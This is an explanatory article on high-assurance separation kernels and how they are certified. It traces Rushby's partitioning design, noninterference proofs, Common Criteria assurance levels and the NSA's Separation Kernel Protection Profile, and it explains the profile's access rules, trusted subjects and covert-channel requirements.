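# High-assurance separation kernels and their certification regimes

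## Separation kernels and security evaluation: the basic ideas, 1981 to 2003

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides one computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only along routes configured in advance. A partition is an isolated compartment with its own share of memory, devices and processor time. The idea comes from military computing, and closely related kernels are used in aircraft, where one processor often runs several functions of unequal importance. Three separation kernels are well documented publicly. US authorities certified INTEGRITY-178B, from the American company Green Hills Software, against a set of requirements specific to separation kernels. PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, has German certificates, but they include no claim that it meets such a set. Muen is an open-source kernel known mainly for mathematical proofs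 about its code, and no certificate of its own has been found.

The problem behind all three is how one machine can run programs that don't trust each other. Giving each program its own computer works, but it adds expense, weight and power consumption. On a shared machine, software has to keep the programs apart, and somebody has to be able to check that it does. AI agents have given the problem a new form because they write code and run it immediately, often on machines that hold other people's data.

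### Why large kernels resisted verification

During the 1970s, designers favoured the security kernel, which put all the security-critical code in one place. The aim was to prove that code correct so that security would not depend on the rest of the system. Military versions gave every program and file a label such as SECRET or UNCLASSIFIED and enforced one rule across the whole system: a program could read only at its own level or below, and write only at its own level or above, so that information could not flow to a lower level.

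John Rushby, then a computer scientist at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, argued against this design in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), using a printer queue as an example. The program that runs the queue has to read files from users at every level, so it must run at the highest level. But a program at the highest level may not write downward, and deleting a file counts as writing, so the queue program cannot delete a low-level file after printing it. Designers usually declared such a program a "trusted process" and exempted it from the rule. Real systems accumulated many of these exemptions, including for backup programs and network software, and the proof of the kernel did not cover the exempt code. Nobody had a theory of what to prove about the kernel and the exempt programs taken together.

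The ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, was an even worse fit. Upward messages went through freely, but a human officer had to approve each downward one. The Guard ran on KSOS, a security kernel that permitted only upward flow. Downward messages, which were the reason for having a Guard, therefore went through trusted processes whose only purpose was to bypass the kernel. According to a survey that Rushby quotes, verifying those processes took far more resources than planned. The KSOS developers also proved properties mainly of the kernel's specification and supplied only illustrative proofs for the working code.

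The standard test for a kernel of this kind, repeated by Levin, Irvine and Nguyen (2006) in *An Analysis of Three Kernel-based Multilevel Security Architectures*, is that programs cannot bypass or tamper with the kernel and that it is small enough for complete analysis. Size was the difficulty for general-purpose kernels. Rushby (1984) complained in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* that a kernel that performs all the trusted functions of a system tends to become large, complex and unstructured.

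### Separate computers in one box

Rushby's remedy started from a hypothetical hardware arrangement in which each user has a private computer with a single wire to a shared file server. Only the file server needs to be trusted, and it runs one program. Most of the security comes from the absence of other wires, which anyone can check by looking.

A network encryption device illustrates the idea well. It has a secret side, which receives readable messages from a host computer, an encryption unit, and a network side, which sends out the encrypted result. User data must never reach the network in readable form. The secret side and the network side have to communicate for the device to work, so security depends on the channels between them. If each of the three parts is in its own box, with one wire from the secret side to the encryption unit and another from there to the network side, the requirement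 can be checked by inspecting the wiring and trusting the encryption unit. The software in the other two boxes can be large and full of bugs, as such software usually is, without violating the requirement.

Three boxes cost more than one, so Rushby proposed a kernel whose only job was to re-create the separate boxes on one processor, so faithfully that the software inside each could not detect the difference. Information would move between the simulated machines only along known wires. Such a kernel does not use secrecy levels, and the encryption program needs no exemption from its rules because that program is just the component with a wire on each side.

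The encryption program must still be trusted, because it would expose the secret if it sent out readable text. A subject is an active program inside a partition, and the encryption program is a trusted subject, which means it may cause flows that the basic policy forbids to others. But it is now a separate program with a concrete task, and an evaluator can examine it without also examining the kernel. Rushby expected sceptics to object that a system's components interact, so nobody can study them one at a time. He replied that a conventional kernel contains exactly the same interactions but hides them.

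### How the kernel keeps the partitions apart

In this example, the secret, encryption and network partitions share one processor. Before the machine starts, an engineer prepares the configuration vector, which lists the partitions, the resources each one owns and the flows allowed between them. Here it lists two flows, from secret to encryption and from encryption to network. In the strictest designs, nothing can add a third flow while the machine is running.

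Each time a program reads or writes memory, a circuit in the processor called the memory-management unit checks the address against a table. The kernel prepares one table for each partition, and the partitions cannot access any of these tables. If an intruder takes over the network program and tries an address that belongs to the secret partition, the hardware refuses the access and transfers control to the kernel.

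A typical separation kernel gives each partition a fixed slot of processor time. When the slot ends, a timer interrupts the running program, and the kernel copies the processor's registers into a save area for that partition before loading the next partition's registers. If the kernel missed a register, the network program could read secret data left in it.

Devices need the same treatment. The network card belongs to the network partition alone, and on many machines a device's control registers are accessed through ordinary memory addresses, so the table that protects memory also protects the card. Direct memory access (DMA) bypasses this protection because it lets a device read and write memory using absolute addresses that never pass through the memory-management unit. A hostile program in the network partition could use the card to send the secret partition's memory over the network.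 The designer has to ban DMA, have the kernel check every request, or rely on extra hardware that checks the device's addresses.

The kernel can build a wire from a region of memory that appears in two tables, writable for the sender and read-only for the receiver. The secret program puts a message there during its slot. In the next slot, the encryption program reads the message, encrypts it and writes the result to a second shared region. The network program reads the result from there and passes it to the card. The network program can never address the memory that held the unencrypted message.

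Rushby cited a working kernel of this sort, the Secure User Environment (SUE), which the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment at Malvern, England, had built for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. The builders kept it small by leaving features out. Every partition had a permanent place in real memory, so the kernel needed no virtual memory management. They banned DMA and recovered the lost speed with special-purpose hardware. SUE also had no scheduler, so each partition ran until it yielded the processor. A partition that never yielded would stall the rest, but Rushby classed that as a reliability problem, since the whole machine served a single function.

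A general-purpose operating system, by contrast, creates processes, files and user accounts on demand and allocates memory and processor time as requests come in, because its designers cannot know what people will run. Most customers buy such a system for that flexibility, which also makes the possible interactions hard to list. An ordinary hypervisor (Rushby's term was virtual machine monitor) is closer to a separation kernel, since it also gives each guest an apparent machine of its own. But a hypervisor of the kind Rushby described provides exact copies of the underlying hardware so that existing operating systems will run on it, whereas a separation kernel can offer something much simpler. A separation kernel must also provide communication channels between particular partitions and rule out all others, which hypervisors were never meant to do.

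### Information flow, covert channels and noninterference

Information flows from one partition to another when something the first does changes what the second observes. This covers more than copying files. If the network program can detect, by any means, which of two things the secret program did, information has flowed.

A covert channel is an unintended route for information. Suppose the kernel handed out memory on request from a common pool. The secret program could signal a 1 by emptying the pool and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the network program could read the signal by requesting memory and seeing whether it got any. Neither program would touch the other's data. Levin and colleagues note that security kernels which reallocate resources while running have trouble with covert channels for this reason, and that designers of separation kernels commonly respond by fixing the allocation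 in advance. This removes the common pool that the programs could use to signal. Channels that use timing are harder to remove. In SUE, each partition decided when to hand over the processor, so a program could in principle signal by varying how long it ran, provided that the receiver had access to a clock.

Some leakage may be unavoidable if a system is to do its job. In Rushby's full version of the encryption device, message headers must stay unencrypted so that the network can route the messages, which requires an extra wire that bypasses the encryption unit. A hostile program on the secret side could disguise user data as headers. Rushby therefore puts a "censor" on that wire, a small program that checks whether the traffic looks like legitimate headers. He claims only that a fairly simple censor can reduce the rate of leakage to an acceptable level. *Architectural Implications of Covert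 Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) went further, arguing that covert channels called for fundamental changes in the architecture of multilevel systems.

Noninterference, an idea from Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, turns the definition of information flow into a mathematical test. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives this form of the test. Let α be any sequence of actions followed by an action a of the network partition, and let purge(α) be α without the actions of partitions that may not influence the network partition. The system is secure if a produces the same output after purge(α) as after α. This test gives the wrong answer in the encryption example. If the policy forbids the secret partition to influence the network partition, purging removes the messages themselves, so the encryption partition has nothing to encrypt and the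 network partition's output changes even though nothing has gone wrong. A policy that allows the influence also allows the secret partition to send readable text to the network partition. The designer needs an intransitive policy, in which secret may influence encryption and encryption may influence network, but secret may not influence network directly. Thomas Haigh and William Young found a workable definition, which Rushby adopted. It removes an action of the secret partition only if no action of the encryption partition follows it.

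Even then, a system could satisfy intransitive noninterference while its encryption program passed every message along unencrypted, because Rushby treats the correct behaviour of the go-between as a separate problem. The definition was also hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt at policies of this kind was incorrect, and Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for verifying systems against their definition was incorrect too. Given these earlier errors, Rushby had a computer check the proof of the replacement theorem.

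### Proving separation

Proving that a kernel provides two channels and no others is awkward because the proof has to permit some flows while excluding all others. In his 1981 paper, Rushby therefore cut the permitted wires first. If the secret and encryption partitions communicate through a shared object X, he replaces X with two private objects, X1 for one partition and X2 for the other, and does the same for the second wire. If the partitions are then completely isolated, the wires must have been the only channels. By 1992 Rushby was reporting that other researchers had found a subtle flaw in this argument, though the method for proving complete isolation had needed only minor corrections.

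That method, "proof of separability", works with views. Let S(x) be everything the secret partition can perceive when the machine is in state x, and N(x) the same for the network partition. Suppose the processor carries out an operation on behalf of the secret partition and the machine moves from state x to state y. Two things must hold:

- S(y) is the state that a private machine, belonging to the secret partition alone, would have reached from S(x).
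- N(y) = N(x), so the network partition perceives no change.

Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. For instance, activity by another partition's device must not change S, and the next operation executed for the secret partition must depend only on what that partition can perceive. If all six conditions hold for every step, they hold for any run of the machine, however long. The unwinding theorem in Rushby's 1992 report uses the same strategy for noninterference, replacing a claim about endless sequences of actions with conditions on individual steps.

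Information flow analysis, the technique in use at the time, could not do this. It tracked which variables an operation touched and ignored their values. When the kernel switches from the secret partition to the network partition, it has to touch the saved registers of both, so the analysis rejects the switch even though it is plainly safe. The technique also could not deal with interrupts, and handling them was a large part of what SUE did.

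None of Rushby's six conditions refers to how long anything takes. A kernel could satisfy every one of them and still leak through timing.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Most buyers cannot read a security proof, and many would not get to see the source code anyway, so governments set up a system in which independent laboratories examine products for them. The international standard for these evaluations is the Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408.

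The developer first writes a security target, the document that states the claims against which evaluators will judge the product. It names the target of evaluation (TOE), which is the exact version of the product, including any hardware. The TOE security functions (TSF) are the parts of the TOE that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. In the security target, the developer may also claim conformance to a protection profile, a reusable statement of requirements for a whole class of products. A government that wants to buy separation kernels can write one profile and ask every vendor to meet it.

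The developer then hires an accredited laboratory, which studies the design evidence, repeats some or all of the developer's tests and tries to break the product. A national authority oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Members of the international arrangement recognise one another's certificates, although not automatically at the highest levels. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page cautions buyers against using an evaluation as their only measure of risk. In the encryption device, for example, if the target of evaluation is the kernel, the certificate does not cover the encryption program, which is someone else's responsibility.

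How thoroughly the laboratory examines a product depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL). Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022), the edition that governs evaluations today, lists the seven levels. From EAL2 upward, each level includes a rating of the attacker the product must withstand. This rating, called attack potential, combines expertise, time, access and equipment.

| Level | Official name | Main evidence added | Attack potential to withstand |
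|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic interface specification, user guidance | No rating; search for publicly known flaws, plus testing |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller design description, controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code, complete interface specification | Enhanced-basic |
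| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semiformal specification and design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy, complete mapping of the source code to the design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal presentation of the high-level design, independent confirmation of all developer tests | High |

A "semiformal" notation has restricted syntax and defined meanings, as in a structured diagram, while a "formal" one is mathematical. EAL4 is the first level to require source code, EAL5 the first to require a semiformal design, and EAL6 the first to require a formal model of the policy. Even EAL7 requires formal work only down to the high-level design. People check a documented mapping from that design to the source code, and no level requires a mathematical proof about the code itself.

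A level also measures how deeply a product was examined, not how much security is claimed for it. A product with very modest claims can reach a high level, and two products at the same level may have different claims, so the security target and any protection profile matter as much as the level. A plus sign after the level, as in EAL6+, means that the developer added requirements or replaced some with stricter ones. A developer cannot remove requirements from a level and still claim it.

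Under the Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. Above that level, developers more or less have to plan for evaluation from the start. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with tightly focused security functions that lend themselves to extensive formal analysis. A separation kernel fits that description about as well as any operating-system software could.

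The current version of the Common Criteria is CC:2022 Release 1, which evaluators must apply with its latest errata. Common Criteria's *Publications* page gives 30 June 2024 as the last date for starting a new evaluation under the previous version, 3.1, with some transitional arrangements until the end of 2027. ISO has since published newer editions. The new Part 5, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in April 2026 and keeps the seven levels. The changes to ISO/IEC's Part 3, on assurance requirements, are limited to revised terminology and one missing item. The 2026 certificates on the certification body Combitech's *Current certifications* list still cite CC:2022.

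One change in CC:2022 directly affects kernels. The standard's summary of EAL6 refers to a formal model of selected security policies, but the detailed requirement is now for a formal model of the entire TSF, according to *Formal methods* (2025), a guidance note from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Modelling a large TSF would take a daunting amount of mathematics, which gives developers another reason to keep the TSF small.

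### MILS: building systems from evaluated parts

By the early 2000s, US defence researchers had combined Rushby's design with security evaluation in an approach called MILS (multiple independent levels of security). Each component runs in its own partition on top of a separation kernel and enforces its own small policy. Evaluators examine each component only as closely as its risk warrants. In the encryption device, they would examine the encryption program thoroughly but might not examine the network software at all, because it never holds readable secrets.

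MILS appealed to governments largely for economic reasons. Evaluating a complete military system at a high level is slow and expensive, and a change to any part can mean evaluating the whole system again. With MILS, an authority could evaluate the kernel once, at the highest practical level, and reuse the result in a radio, an aircraft and a message guard. But the security of each system then depends on the kernel. If the kernel lets the network partition read the secret partition's memory, evaluating the encryption program gives no assurance that the secrets are safe. A component that guards a boundary must also be impossible to bypass, active on every message, safe from tampering and simple enough to evaluate, and it can meet the first three conditions only if the kernel works correctly.

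Rushby's original kind of separation kernel controls flows between whole partitions. Levin and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School preferred a kernel that could also restrict individual subjects to individual resources, so that a faulty program could do less damage. Their model was a draft from the US National Security Agency, the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP).

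## What the US Separation Kernel Protection Profile required, 2003 to 2007

The US National Security Agency (NSA) started the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP) project in 2003. The agency's Information Assurance Directorate issued the resulting *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007) as part of a programme of security standards for information systems. High robustness was the highest of three grades in US defence policy, above medium and basic. It combined the strongest protection mechanisms with high assurance that they worked, and the Directorate considered it necessary where valuable data and sophisticated attackers made an attempted break-in likely.

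Timothy Levin, Thuy Nguyen and Cynthia Irvine of the Naval Postgraduate School and Michael McEvilley of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, wrote the profile. Three years after publication, they explained their choices and listed their mistakes in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*. They recall that they began with an unpublished draft by members of The Open Group, an industry standards body, and that much of what followed had no precedent. The US government had never sanctioned a high-robustness profile for a product. The NSA had manuals for writing basic and medium profiles but none for high ones, and the Common Criteria lacked suitable wording for several requirements they wanted to impose, especially on hardware.

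Some of the delay came from disagreements that lasted almost to the end. In April 2006, nearly two years after the first public draft, Nguyen, Levin and Irvine still described hardware assurance as unresolved in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile*. The rule for which flows a kernel permits had been stable for two years, then went through three new versions between August and October 2006.

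A profile also needs its own evaluation, which checks the document rather than a product. COACT, a commercial laboratory, evaluated this one between December 2006 and July 2007. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which ran the US certification scheme, reported in its *Validation Report* (2007) that the profile had passed and that its requirements were justified, internally consistent and technically sound. The validators called it a very good set of requirements for particular, rigorously defined applications, but added that it was not intended for general-purpose operating systems, although such a system could run on top of a separation kernel.

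### Rules for partitions and rules for programs

In a traditional separation kernel, every program in a partition has the same rights. Nguyen and colleagues considered this a significant weakness in a highly robust system and wanted the kernel to support least privilege, the principle that each program gets only the access it needs for its job. Least privilege limits damage, reduces the number of possible interactions analysts have to consider, and makes audit records more precise about which program was responsible.

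The SKPP has two levels of rules for information flow. It describes every flow by a subject, a resource and a mode, which is read or write. A write moves information from the subject to the resource, and a read moves it the other way. Each subject and each resource belongs to exactly one partition, so every flow is also a flow between two partitions or within one. Partition-to-partition (P2P) rules state which partitions may exchange information and in which direction. Subject-to-resource (S2R) rules do the same for individual programs and individual buffers, files or devices.

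Suppose the encryption partition in the previous section's device owns a buffer called the inbox, and the network partition owns one called the outbox. The secret partition runs a messaging program, which sends text for encryption, and a logging program, which has no reason to send anything. The P2P rules let the secret partition write to the encryption partition, and the encryption partition write to the network partition. These rules apply to whole partitions, so they can't block the logging program without also blocking the messaging program. The S2R rules can give only the messaging program access to the inbox.

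By default, the kernel allowed no information to flow. A single operation can cause several flows, and the Information Assurance Directorate required the kernel to refuse the whole operation if the rules forbade any one of them. A developer could also model a device that uses direct memory access as a subject, so that the same rules would apply to it.

Some reviewers of the drafts asked why a kernel needed two levels, since a tool could merge them beforehand into one list of permitted accesses. Levin and colleagues replied that a merged list might be mathematically simpler but would be much harder for people to understand. A real system's S2R table may be very large, but if the data were configured correctly, a site's security officer could grasp the policy by reading the much shorter P2P table. The kernel had to apply both sets of rules, but it could merge them at start-up and store the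 result in the processor's memory-protection hardware, provided that trusted code did this.

### The access rule, as drafted and as published

The argument for two levels depends on the P2P table being a real limit. In the July 2004 draft it was. Writing s for a subject, r for a resource, m for the mode and p(·) for the partition that something belongs to, the original rule was:

```
allowed(s, r, m)  =  [s, r, m] ∈ S2R   and   [p(s), p(r), m] ∈ P2P
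```

Both tables had to permit a flow. In August 2006 the authors relaxed this rule for vendors who wanted to implement only one level, letting a system have either policy active, or both. In September the NSA's managers told them to restate the rule as an ordered series of checks, like ordinary file permissions, where each entry could be "allow", "deny" or "null". The kernel would check the S2R entry first and consult the P2P table only if that entry was null.

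The paper objected that a protection profile should state what a product must achieve and leave the construction to the vendor. It also disputed that the finer-grained rule should always take precedence, arguing that a site's own security officer was better placed to choose. Its other objection was that explicit denials add complexity, because they can conflict with permissions and confuse the people who write them.

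The published rule, which dates from October 2006, drops the prescribed order of checks but keeps the three values:

```
allowed(s, r, m)  =
    if the subject-level policy is active:
        S2R(s, r, m) = allow
        or ( S2R(s, r, m) = null  and  P2P(p(s), p(r), m) = allow )
    and, if the partition-level policy is active:
        P2P(p(s), p(r), m) = allow
```

When only the subject-level policy is active, this gives the same answers as the September version. An "allow" in the S2R table overrides the P2P table. The profile calls this setting the least privilege abstraction, and the table below applies it to the encryption device.

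| Attempted write | P2P entry | S2R entry | Original rule | Published rule, least privilege abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging program to inbox | allow | allow | permits | permits |
| Encryption program to outbox | allow | allow | permits | permits |
| Logging program to inbox | allow | none | refuses | permits |
| Messaging program to outbox | none | allow | refuses | permits |

The write in the last row is the most dangerous. The messaging program is in the secret partition and the outbox belongs to the network partition, so this write puts readable text on the network without passing through the encryption program. Under the original rule, an engineer would have to make the same mistake in both tables to allow it. Under the published rule, one wrong S2R entry is enough, and an officer who reads only the P2P table will not see the mistake. The logging program's case is milder.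 It gains access because nobody wrote an entry for it, and an explicit "deny" would stop it.

A developer could avoid the override by choosing the partition abstraction instead, in which the kernel checks only the P2P table. That would block the write to the outbox, but it would also remove the distinction between the messaging program and the logger. The formula also allows both policies to be active, which would block the write too. Under the profile's text, however, the developer is to configure one abstraction or the other.

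Levin and colleagues suggested that vendors implement the original rule as the default. The published rule also permits every access that the original permits, so this default introduces no states that need further analysis. They also conceded that the late change had left inconsistencies in the document. One passage still states that the least privilege abstraction uses both sets of authorisations to decide on a flow, and the justification for the covert-channel requirements still assumes that the kernel enforces both policies equally. COACT, which began its evaluation two months after the change, had nevertheless passed the profile as internally consistent.

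### Finding the trusted subjects

A buyer needs to know which subjects are trusted, because the security of the system depends on their behaviour. The authors' method was to pick out from the P2P rules a subset of flows that contains no cycles. In their 2010 paper they named it the PIFP Acyclic Subset, or PAS, where PIFP is the profile's term for the whole flow policy. Every permitted flow must then satisfy this condition:

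```
allowed(s, r, m)   implies   [p(s), p(r), m] ∈ PAS   or   s is a trusted subject
```

Suppose the encryption device also needs acknowledgements, so the network program writes them into a buffer in the secret partition. Information can now travel in a circle, from secret to encryption to network and back to secret. The subset must leave out at least one of these three flows. If the designer leaves out the write from encryption to network, the subset contains network to secret and secret to encryption. The encryption program then becomes a trusted subject, which is sensible because secret data passes through it to reach the outside world.

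The condition would also be met if the designer left out the acknowledgements instead, in which case the network program would count as trusted and the encryption program would not. The mathematics requires a break somewhere in the circle, but a person who understands the application has to decide where.

The method also allows harmless cycles. For example, when two partitions both hold SECRET data and exchange it freely, the designer treats them as one class and ignores any cycle inside it.

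The published text called the subset a partial order, which Levin and colleagues later corrected to "acyclic". A partial order must include indirect relations, so if secret may flow to encryption and encryption to network, it must also contain a flow from secret directly to network, which is the one flow the device exists to prevent. The corrected version permits the intransitive policies described in the previous section. However, in the simple device without acknowledgements, both flows fit into an acyclic subset, so the condition marks nothing as trusted, even though the encryption program could still leak secret data by failing to encrypt it. For the program to be marked as trusted, the designer must deliberately leave its outgoing flow out of the subset.

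The override in the published rule weakens the method further. If an S2R entry lets the messaging program write straight to the outbox, that flow lies outside the P2P rules and therefore outside the subset, and the condition is satisfied only if the messaging program is trusted. That one table entry makes a large piece of ordinary software on the secret side critical. The paper presents an alternative as compelling. The P2P table would contain no cycles, every flow would need S2R permission, and only a program on the trusted list could go beyond P2P. The kernel would then refuse the write to the outbox unless somebody had explicitly listed the messaging program as trusted.

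### Changing the rules while the machine runs

All of this assumes that the tables do not change after start-up. The Information Assurance Directorate required every kernel to support configuration changes while the machine was stopped, and made changes during operation optional. It allowed them for practical reasons, such as the need to reassign a failed device's work during a mission without a restart.

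The safest option for such a change is to load several complete configuration vectors in advance and let an authorised subject select one. Evaluators can examine each vector beforehand, though the kernel must still remain secure during the switch. A developer could also let an authorised subject alter individual entries, either within fixed constraints or without any. The evidence is harder to produce for constrained changes than for preloaded vectors, and hardest for unconstrained changes. Enforcement of the flow rules also depends on any program that can rewrite them, so that program needs as much scrutiny as the kernel. For unconstrained changes, the Separation Kernel Protection Profile expresses doubt that a vendor could convincingly define a secure transition, and cites a mathematical result that no general procedure can decide whether arbitrary policy changes are safe.

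The kernel also had to test itself at start-up and at intervals afterwards, limit each partition's memory and processor time, and record denied operations. If it detected that it was no longer in a secure state, it had to recover or halt. It had to produce audit records and make them available, but the National Information Assurance Partnership noted that storing and analysing them was up to the application's designers.

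### The evidence, compared with EAL6

The profile's assurance requirements combine the EAL6 package, stricter requirements from EAL7, and new ones written where the Common Criteria had nothing suitable. In the profile's comparison with EAL6, which covers 36 families of requirements, eleven families have no counterpart in EAL6, five are set at a higher level, and none is lower. The main entries are below. Within each family, a higher number means a more demanding component. An asterisk marks a requirement written or reworded for the profile.

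| Subject (Common Criteria family) | EAL6 | SKPP | What the SKPP demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model (ADV_SPM) | 3 | 3 | Formal model of the security policy |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | 3 | 4* | Formal description of the kernel's interface |
| High-level design (ADV_HLD) | 4 | 4* | Semiformal description of the subsystems |
| Low-level design (ADV_LLD) | 2 | 2* | Semiformal description of each module, including its algorithm |
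| Source code (ADV_IMP) | 3 | 3* | Code for the entire TSF |
| Internal structure (ADV_INT) | 2 | 3* | Minimal complexity throughout the TSF |
| Correspondence (ADV_RCR) | 2 | 3 | Proof between formal descriptions, semiformal argument elsewhere |
| Trusted initialization (ADV_INI) | none | 1* | Design and tests of the start-up code |
| Configuration and load tools (ADV_CTD, ADV_LTD) | none | 1* | Design of both tools |
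| Platform (five APT families) | none | 1* | Specification, tests and attack analysis of bought-in hardware |
| Depth of testing (ATE_DPT) | 2 | 3 | Tests down to the source code |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | 2 | 3 | Evaluators repeat every developer test |
| Covert channels (AVA_CCA) | 2 | 2* | Systematic search, with checks by the NSA |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VLA) | 4 | 4* | Resistance to high attack potential |
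| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | none | 3 | Procedure for reporting and correcting flaws |
| Assurance maintenance (AMA_AMP) | none | 1* | Plan for keeping the rating as the product changes |

The published profile claims no evaluation assurance level (EAL). Early drafts discussed claiming EAL6+ for this package, but the authors dropped the idea because the package contained so many new requirements, and because nobody at the NSA had approved an analysis showing that these amounted to an addition to EAL6. The profile's rationale for one assumption still mentions EAL6+, which Levin and colleagues attribute to an editorial oversight. The first certified product nevertheless received the EAL6+ label, which the authors disputed.

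Even a high evaluation assurance level (EAL) would not have guaranteed high robustness. Levin and colleagues give the example of a product that meets every EAL7 requirement but would not qualify as high robustness because its target of evaluation excludes the hardware.

### Where the formal proof stops

Developers had to write the security policy as a mathematical model. The access formula above would have been enough for its core, but they could choose another form. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010), in the slides for *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, remark that the NSA seems to have encouraged GWV, a model of separation named after its creators, David Greve, Matthew Wilding and Mark Vanfleet.

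The next document was the functional specification, which describes everything a program can ask the kernel to do, including every parameter, error message and effect. The developer had to supply a semiformal version covering the whole TSF and a formal version of the interface, then prove that the formal version corresponded to the policy model. For example, if the model forbade the secret partition from affecting the network partition, the proof had to show that no specified kernel call allowed it to do so.

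The profile did not require formal proof beyond that point. The high-level design, which divides the kernel into subsystems, only had to be semiformal, whereas EAL7 calls for a formal presentation. The low-level design was also semiformal, but it had to describe each module's algorithm so fully that two programmers working from it would produce code that behaved the same way. The developer had to demonstrate, by a structured argument that people could check, that these documents corresponded to each other and that the source code corresponded to the low-level design. The evaluators verified the formal proofs selectively.

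The gap matters because many kernel errors arise in the code. Suppose the formal specification states that after a switch of partitions, the network program can read only its own register values, and the developer proves that this satisfies the policy. A programmer then forgets one register in the routine that saves and restores them. The proof remains valid, but the network program can read a value that the secret program left behind. A tester might notice the omission, as might a reviewer who compares the routine with the design, but the mandatory proof cannot reveal it because the proof does not refer to the routine.

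The Information Assurance Directorate tried to make such errors easier to find by requiring simple code. Developers had to build the TSF in layers, with calls normally going from a higher layer to the one below. They had to leave out functions irrelevant to security, justify any unused code, and give each internal module access only to the data it needed. Evaluators examined a sample of modules and had to confirm that the modules were simple enough to analyse. These requirements make review more reliable, but evaluators could still miss a fault in a module outside their sample.

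Evaluators also received the source code of the whole TSF, in the form the programmers used, along with the compiler and build instructions. They rebuilt the kernel and checked that the result was identical to the version under test. A match shows that nobody substituted different source code, but it would not reveal a fault in the compiler, since the rebuilt version would contain the same fault.

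### Start-up code, tools and bought-in hardware

In the Common Criteria, functional requirements apply only to the TSF. A separation kernel also depends on software that finishes running before enforcement starts. If the start-up code loads the wrong table, even a correctly working kernel will enforce the wrong policy. The profile therefore included separate requirements for this software. The National Information Assurance Partnership considered these near-duplicates of existing Common Criteria requirements, rewritten for supporting functions.

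The start-up code had to check the integrity of the kernel's code and data, then either put the kernel into a secure state that matched the configuration vector or halt the machine. Afterwards, the start-up code could not interfere with the kernel. Developers could describe this code informally, though the profile required more than that for the kernel. Evaluators still had to repeat all the developer's tests of the start-up code and add their own.

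The configuration tool had to translate the vector between human-readable and machine-readable forms without altering its meaning, and seal the result against tampering. The load tool then put the kernel and its vectors where the start-up code could find them, such as in flash memory. For delivery to the customer, the developer had to protect the product with a cryptographic signature or a keyed checksum and send the keys by a separate route.

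These requirements protect the configuration from corruption, but they don't prevent an engineer from choosing a bad one. If an engineer wrongly permits the messaging program to write to the outbox, a correct tool will still translate, seal and load that entry. The evaluation did not cover whether a particular configuration suits its application. The Information Assurance Directorate left that judgement to the designers of the larger system.

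Hardware was the hardest part to settle. The memory-management unit enforces much of the separation, so a high-robustness evaluation has to include it. But chip makers treat their designs as trade secrets and seldom share them with customers. Nguyen and colleagues also worried that an adversary might tamper with a component once its use in a particular product became known. Freezing the hardware after the initial design would have countered that threat, but they judged it prohibitively expensive.

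The published solution was a new class of requirements for mass-produced components from third parties. It replaced some of the usual demands for design documents, tests and vulnerability analysis. The developer had to:

- identify the types of component, by model or by specification, and the rules for assembling them;
- analyse how each type affects security, including any permitted variation such as processor speed;
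- obtain complete specifications of the interfaces, even those that the kernel does not use;
- provide acceptance tests to show that a particular component is suitable;
- test every interface that application programs can reach, along with the internal ones that the kernel uses, and consider all of these in the search for vulnerabilities.

This went well beyond the Common Criteria of the time, but all the evidence concerned what a component did at its interfaces. None of the five families required evidence about a processor's internal design, so a flaw that did not show up in the specifications or tests could remain in a certified system.

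### Testing and maintenance

Developers had to test every external interface of the TSF completely. They also had to show that their tests could demonstrate that the TSF matched its high-level design, low-level design and source code, whereas EAL6 requires this only down to the low-level design. Evaluators then reran the developer's entire test suite and added tests of their own. This testing has a reasonable chance of finding the missing register if somebody wrote a test that fills every register before a switch and inspects them all afterwards.

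A certificate applies to one exact version, and even a kernel needs corrections. The profile required a procedure for accepting reports of security flaws, tracking them, and automatically sending corrections to registered users. It also required a maintenance plan in which the developer defined the evaluated starting point, the kinds of change covered, the schedule of releases and audits, and the conditions under which maintenance would end. A security analyst with stated qualifications had to oversee the process. None of the seven standard assurance levels includes flaw handling or maintenance planning, so a product could reach EAL7 without either.

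### Covert channels and attacks by the NSA

The access rule governed resources that programs could name, such as the inbox. The profile treated a forbidden flow through one of these as a flaw in the kernel. Covert channels instead arose from resources that the kernel kept for its own use, for instance when one program's activity changed how long another had to wait. Ideally, the profile stated, partitions would be unable to detect one another's patterns of processor use, and it suggested fixed time slots to achieve this.

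The profile required the kernel to limit the capacity of covert channels between partitions to a maximum, but not to eliminate them. The Information Assurance Directorate left the figure blank for each vendor to fill in for its own product. Two kernels could therefore both conform to the profile while leaking at very different rates, and a buyer had to read the security target to learn a kernel's limit.

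The developer had to search systematically for covert channels and document the procedure and its assumptions. They also had to estimate each channel's capacity under worst-case conditions and describe the most harmful way to exploit it. NSA evaluators, rather than the commercial laboratory, then had to confirm the analysis and test parts of it. The estimates cover only the channels that the developer's method can find.

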